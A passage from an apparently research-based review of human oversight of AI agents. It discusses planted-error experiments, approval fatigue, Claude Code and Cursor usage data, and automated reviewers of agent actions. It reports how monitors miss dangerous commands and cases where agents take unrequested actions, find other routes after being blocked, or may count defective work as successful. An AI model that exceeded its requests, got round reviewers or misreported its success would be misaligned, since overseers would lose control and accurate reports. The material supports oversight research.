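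Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster (0.65 standard deviations) because the list took them to the evidence for a claim and they no longer had to scroll through the record to find it. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so even this benefit is uncertain.

The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was largest when people accepted wrong answers, at 0.85 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 1.88). The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the lists from the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick next to that requirement, which gave them another reason to believe the answer but no new evidence that it was right.

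Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest. They redid the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, but missed an error elsewhere in the work. A list of requirements can't easily show that the agent never opened a better source. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

The experiment may understate the display's effects in everyday use. Participants could browse the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. People busy with something else would probably not redo the task, and might benefit more from the links but also rely more on the ticks.

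Waypoint showed a similar pattern with approval before execution, which made developers more willing to proceed but did not significantly improve their quiz scores. A company that wants to know whether a new review screen makes its agents safer should count the errors people catch, because people can become more confident without catching more errors.

### The same error under different arrangements

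None of these experiments shows whether errors are harder to catch when the AI leads. The older work on the out-of-the-loop problem gives some reason to expect that they are. A direct test would be to plant the same errors at several levels of AI initiative.

In the Lisbon example, the planted error could be a hotel booking for the right days of the wrong month. One group of travellers would get this booking in reply to a request for hotels, and another as an unprompted suggestion. A third group would find it in the AI's half of a joint plan, and a fourth on the approval screen of an AI-led trip. Every group would have to see the same details, or the experiment would compare displays as well as levels of initiative. The error would also have to be in work that the AI does in every group. Otherwise, some travellers who lead the search would choose another hotel and never see the error.

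The test would also need correct bookings, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. It would need several kinds of error, given how much the catch rates varied in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. If each person judged one planted error, and the true catch rates were 60% in one group and 40% in another, the test would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

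No published experiment with AI agents appears to have done this, though several studies have done parts of it. The 1994 experiment with airline pilots compared requested routes with unrequested ones, but the groups were tiny and the content of the help differed between the two conditions. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent's mistakes the same under two schedules of checks, but did not count how many of them people missed.

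*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) nearly tests whether it matters who starts the help. In one study, people could request advice from an AI that was wrong. The next study was identical except that the advice appeared automatically. In both, people who could get advice were more willing to admit that they didn't know, and more often correct, when money was at stake. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so any difference in how often people followed the advice could reflect who took part. Money also made people request advice much less often, so in the first study it affected how many people saw the errors as well as how they responded to them.

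Among experiments with an agent, Yan's comes closest to planting errors, because all 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another set rules in advance, and in a third an AI model decided when to ask the person to check. The model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the request.

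| Who called for the check | Requests for approval per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The system, before every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model, when it judged a check necessary | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Interrupting people less often, and mostly for good reason, did not noticeably improve their decisions. With the AI model, seven of the ten requests for approval concerned something people hadn't asked for, compared with seven of 18 when they had to approve every action. People blocked slightly fewer of these unrequested actions with the AI model, though the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

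Under the users' own rules, people explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so an audit that looked only for human consent would have found it in 90% of these cases. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so here too people's sense of oversight did not reflect how effective it was.

But Yan varied who called for the check, not who led the work. The agent chose every action in all three groups. The rules group also had an extra task before the day began, so Yan compares the three designs as complete packages. An unrequested action is also a less clear-cut error than a missing refund.

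Planting clear errors has its own drawback, since real work is often less clear-cut. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants knew the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises oversight research for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and some might have checked more carefully if a real customer had been waiting for a refund.

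Still, researchers already have most of what they would need for a direct test in programming. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, used a copilot that suggested one line of code whenever a student paused, and planted errors in some suggestions, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. The 55 students didn't know about these errors. Those who accepted a larger share of all suggestions also accepted more of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.73), partly because the wrong ones count toward the overall share. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) also planted bugs, over 2,636 student sessions, but they came with feedback, so it is better suited to studying how students repair errors than whether they notice them.

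The catch rates from these classrooms can't be compared with those from Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory, because the people, programs and errors were all different. But a single experiment could give two groups of programmers the same error. One group would get the line that ignores refunds as a copilot's suggestion while writing the function themselves, and the other would get the whole function, including that line, from an agent. If the first group caught the error more often, that would be good evidence that leading the work helps people check it.

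## What people say they want and what usage records show

In most of these experiments, researchers decided how much initiative the AI would take. In everyday use, people often choose this themselves by turning suggestions off, approving an agent's actions one at a time, or letting it run on its own. In surveys and vignette experiments, people say what they would accept, while usage records show what they did. These sources cover far more people than most laboratory studies, but they rarely show which errors people missed.

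### Imagining help that nobody asked for

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir asked full-time US workers to imagine preparing a presentation. In the first experiment, 761 people read about help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Some read that they had asked for the help, and others read that the helper had sent an unexpected message beginning "Hey, let me help you with this."

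The second experiment, with 571 people, used an imaginary PowerPoint add-on and distinguished offering help from giving it without asking. The add-on either waited for a request, proposed to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, or announced that it had already made a draft from the user's data. People rated how much the add-on threatened their view of themselves as competent and how willing they were to accept its help.

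| Imagined help from an AI | Threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First experiment: unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second experiment: requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second experiment: offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second experiment: carried out | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In both experiments, people found the AI's help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. A colleague's unrequested help was about as threatening as the AI's, but a colleague's requested help was much less threatening than the AI's. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people expect to return the favour, which they don't expect with an AI.

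Asking first did not make unrequested help less threatening. With about 190 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from 0.18 points less threatening to 0.36 points more, so a large benefit from asking is unlikely. However, carrying out the help only meant attaching a draft that the worker could delete. People might care much more about being asked if the AI were about to email the client or pay for a hotel.

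Harari and Amir argue that unrequested help puts people off because it threatens their self-image. But they randomly assigned only the scenario, and people rated threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, so someone who simply disliked the add-on could have rated it poorly on both. Even taken at face value, the results attribute only about 0.22 of the 0.50-point fall in willingness to threat. An offer raised threat by 0.46 points, and each point of threat went with a 0.47-point drop in willingness.

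### Self-esteem and knowledge of AI

*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 people to imagine that they were writing code for a new feature and taking longer than usual. In one version of the scenario, the participant asked an AI called CoCreator to take over, and in the other, CoCreator offered to take over without being asked. Those who read about the unrequested offer reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence (4.21 against 3.45 out of 7) and less satisfaction with the system (3.14 against 4.23). The difference in confidence was significant after adjusting for age, programming habits and other characteristics, but comparing the averages without these adjustments gives a p-value of about 0.07.

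The loss of confidence was greater among people who said they knew more about AI. The estimates imply a loss of well over a point for someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge, and almost none for someone equally far below. Perhaps more knowledgeable people take an AI's judgment of their work more seriously, or are prouder of their technical skill. But Diebel and colleagues used people's own ratings of their knowledge and did not vary it experimentally, so other differences between the people could explain the result.

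The AI's competence may also matter. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an earlier vignette experiment in which 199 software developers felt threatened by help the AI initiated only when the AI was more competent than they were. If this holds outside vignettes, people could find unrequested help harder to accept as models improve, even though the help would be better.

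CoCreator's two scenarios differed in more than who spoke first. In the unrequested version, the AI remarked that the programmer was taking longer than usual and decided that nobody would review the finished code. In the other version, the programmer noticed the delay privately and chose to skip the review. People may have felt worse in the unrequested version because the AI had criticised them or shut them out of the review. They might have responded much better if the AI had offered help without mentioning their speed and left them free to check the code.

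### What imagined situations leave out

People who read a vignette never see whether the help is any good. A worker who finds an unexpected draft insulting might feel differently after learning that it saves two hours or gets the client's name wrong. Vignettes also measure intentions at one moment, but people may get used to an assistant or grow tired of it over time.

The vignettes also leave out most of the variation in timing. Harari and Amir's message always arrived while the person was working. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* followed 15 developers for five days as an assistant made unprompted suggestions about the quality of their code. The developers engaged with 52% of suggestions made at natural breaks, such as just after they had recorded a set of finished changes, and dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task. They spent an average of 45 seconds interpreting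 well-timed unprompted suggestions and 101 seconds interpreting suggestions they had asked for, though the two kinds may have differed in difficulty. The vignettes may well have tested unrequested help at one of the times when people welcome it least.

By contrast, Rush Hour players in Luo and colleagues' study rated the AI that stepped in by itself somewhat higher than the one they had to call, though the difference was not significant. The AI's arrival meant only that the time limit they had set had run out, whereas CoCreator itself determined that the programmer was too slow.

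User-set limits are a plausible explanation for the difference. They fit the tutoring experiment, where learners who couldn't control the mentor's prompts felt they had less choice. But limits can't be the only factor, because most of the people who arranged food trays with a robot set none and still gave first place to the robot that helped whenever it could. Both they and the players also received help that visibly worked.

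Choosing the terms in advance may reassure people more than answering yes or no when the AI appears, which did not reduce threat in Harari and Amir's experiment. Researchers could test this by giving each player in a second group the timer settings chosen by a player in the first. Lower ratings in the second group would suggest that choosing the settings matters in itself.

### What people would hand over

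Surveys can cover many more tasks than a vignette experiment. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. For one randomly chosen task from each area, each person rated how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

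Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. People wanted the AI to do everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%. The researchers estimated how the amount of automation people wanted varied with their other answers, adjusting for area of life and for differences between people.

| Answer one point higher (out of 5) | Difference in desired automation | 95% confidence interval |
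|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | +0.47 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| Wanting the AI to lead a joint effort | +0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Thinking the task needs collaboration | +0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.03 |

People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the work, but people who wanted more collaboration showed no such tendency either way. This may be because people can collaborate with an AI whether it does most of the work or little of it. For example, one traveller might have the AI do all the searching and booking but want to discuss every choice, while another might do everything personally and use the AI only for advice.

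People answered a question about how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, but Wheeler and colleagues describe the answers as desired collaboration. A person could think a tax return needs a lot of collaboration and still wish it didn't. The leadership and automation questions were both about what people wanted, so their similar wording may explain part of the link between the answers.

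The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it, about 62% viewed it positively, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Their average preferences probably overstate how much the public would delegate to AI, though the differences between tasks may hold more widely.

People who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked for assistance or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming" them. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and argue that people often favour it. Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override the AI's work. Some people may have taken that right for granted,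 but the answers are only limited evidence that people generally want to approve what the AI does.

About 13% asked the AI to keep watching for something or to send reminders. These would be standing requests, much like the Rush Hour timer, so these people might welcome an AI that started by itself as long as they had told it what to look for.

Many workers can't act on their preferences because someone else chose the system. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors could accept or reject the system's suggestions, but bank staff had to explain loan decisions that software had made, and some workers followed schedules that software had drawn up. Lee and colleagues point out that workers may still have to answer for decisions they no longer make. An approval button would give bank employees little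 control if they could not change the decision.

### What Claude Code users do

Usage records from coding agents show how people's choices change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that customers had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval.

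People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and published the most common reasons.

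| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
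| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These pauses let the person make decisions that an approval screen would not, especially when Claude asks them to choose an approach. But the person sees only the approaches that Claude proposes. Anthropic takes the increase in pauses on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To learn whether Claude stops when it should, researchers would also need to know where it went wrong without asking.

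Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude classified the decisions. So even when the agent worked for a long time without approval, the person usually had most of the initiative in planning.

### Better-aimed monitoring or less checking

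Anthropic's preferred explanation for the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions is that experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users interrupt at the right times, they could catch more serious mistakes while making far fewer decisions.

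Experienced users may instead be checking less. Auto-approval removes the chance to reject an action before it happens, so users have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped fewer bad actions overall. Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for interrupting by users' experience, so the increase could be mostly corrections or mostly people losing patience with a slow agent.

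Measuring interruptions per turn may also exaggerate the increase in monitoring. In Anthropic's later analysis, Claude took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. But if the turns of new and experienced users differed by as much, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would stop Claude once per 100 actions, while experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would stop it 0.75 times per 100 actions.

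The mix of users and tasks also changes as session counts rise. People who disliked working with Claude may have left before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of auto-approval among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

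Logs alone can't show whether users catch the AI's mistakes, because they record what people clicked, not what they noticed or missed. For example, if ten of 100 turns contain a serious mistake, two users could each interrupt nine turns with very different results. One might stop nine of the mistakes, while the other interrupts nine harmless turns because Claude is slow and misses all ten mistakes. Asking the users wouldn't help much either, since programmers in the planted-error experiments were often confident in code whose defects they had missed.

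Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help. The results don't settle this, because Claude judged which tasks succeeded and could have counted work as successful when it had a defect that didn't show up in the session record.

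### Replacing routine approvals with an automated check

Some companies have responded to careless approvals by having another AI do the approving. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe how the coding tool Cursor does this. They regard approval fatigue as a safety problem in itself.

Cursor's agent can run a command without review if the user has already allowed it or if it runs in a restricted environment where it can do little damage. A small AI model reviews many of the rest before they run. It compares the action with the user's request and assesses how much harm a mistake would do. If the action is to run a script, the model can open the file to check what the script does. When the model blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds a safer way to continue without involving the user.

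Cursor has made the system the default for new users. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. Interruptions are therefore rare, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through. The user no longer sees most of the actions that the reviewer blocks. This saves time, but the user may not know that the agent keeps attempting risky things.

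Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often people and auto mode, which uses an AI model to review actions, block dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

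In the logs, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be reasonable if nearly all the actions are safe. But in this test, people also approved most of the planted unsafe commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted the files. People who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been faster, less careful workers from the start, so the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue.

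Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people blocked just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Careful reviewers who knew what was at stake would probably have caught more.

The automated check also did somewhat worse on mistakes from real work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advised against using the check as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes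 systems.

### Should a person have to approve every action?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes people's skills and attention, and they warn that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat habitual approvals as a sign of quality when they train the next system, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements to support this prediction.

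Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep the person thinking. A user could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or review a complete set of related changes instead of a stream of separate commands. An organisation could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to check whether they are still paying attention. A reviewer who missed one might take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge people's performance.

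Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It argues that regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since customers get more work out of an agent that rarely stops. But the testers' poor record with dangerous commands supports its case against requiring approval for every action.

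Mitchell and colleagues might agree, because they too see repeated approvals as part of the problem. Removing the routine requests raises a harder question about whether people will keep paying attention. Anthropic's proposal works only if people notice when to step in, and Mitchell and colleagues expect that ability to decline. They might also reply that a stop button is of little use to someone who no longer understands what the agent is doing.

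Some evidence suggests that people look more closely at bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users can reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they catch bad ones. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer and better-chosen requests were no better at blocking unwanted actions. Careful review may therefore require fewer interruptions, but reducing them may not be enough.

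A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that people can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The rule would avoid most interruptions and still cover the non-refundable flight. But it would depend on the system identifying irreversible actions correctly, and it would miss a series of harmless-looking edits that together ruin the work.
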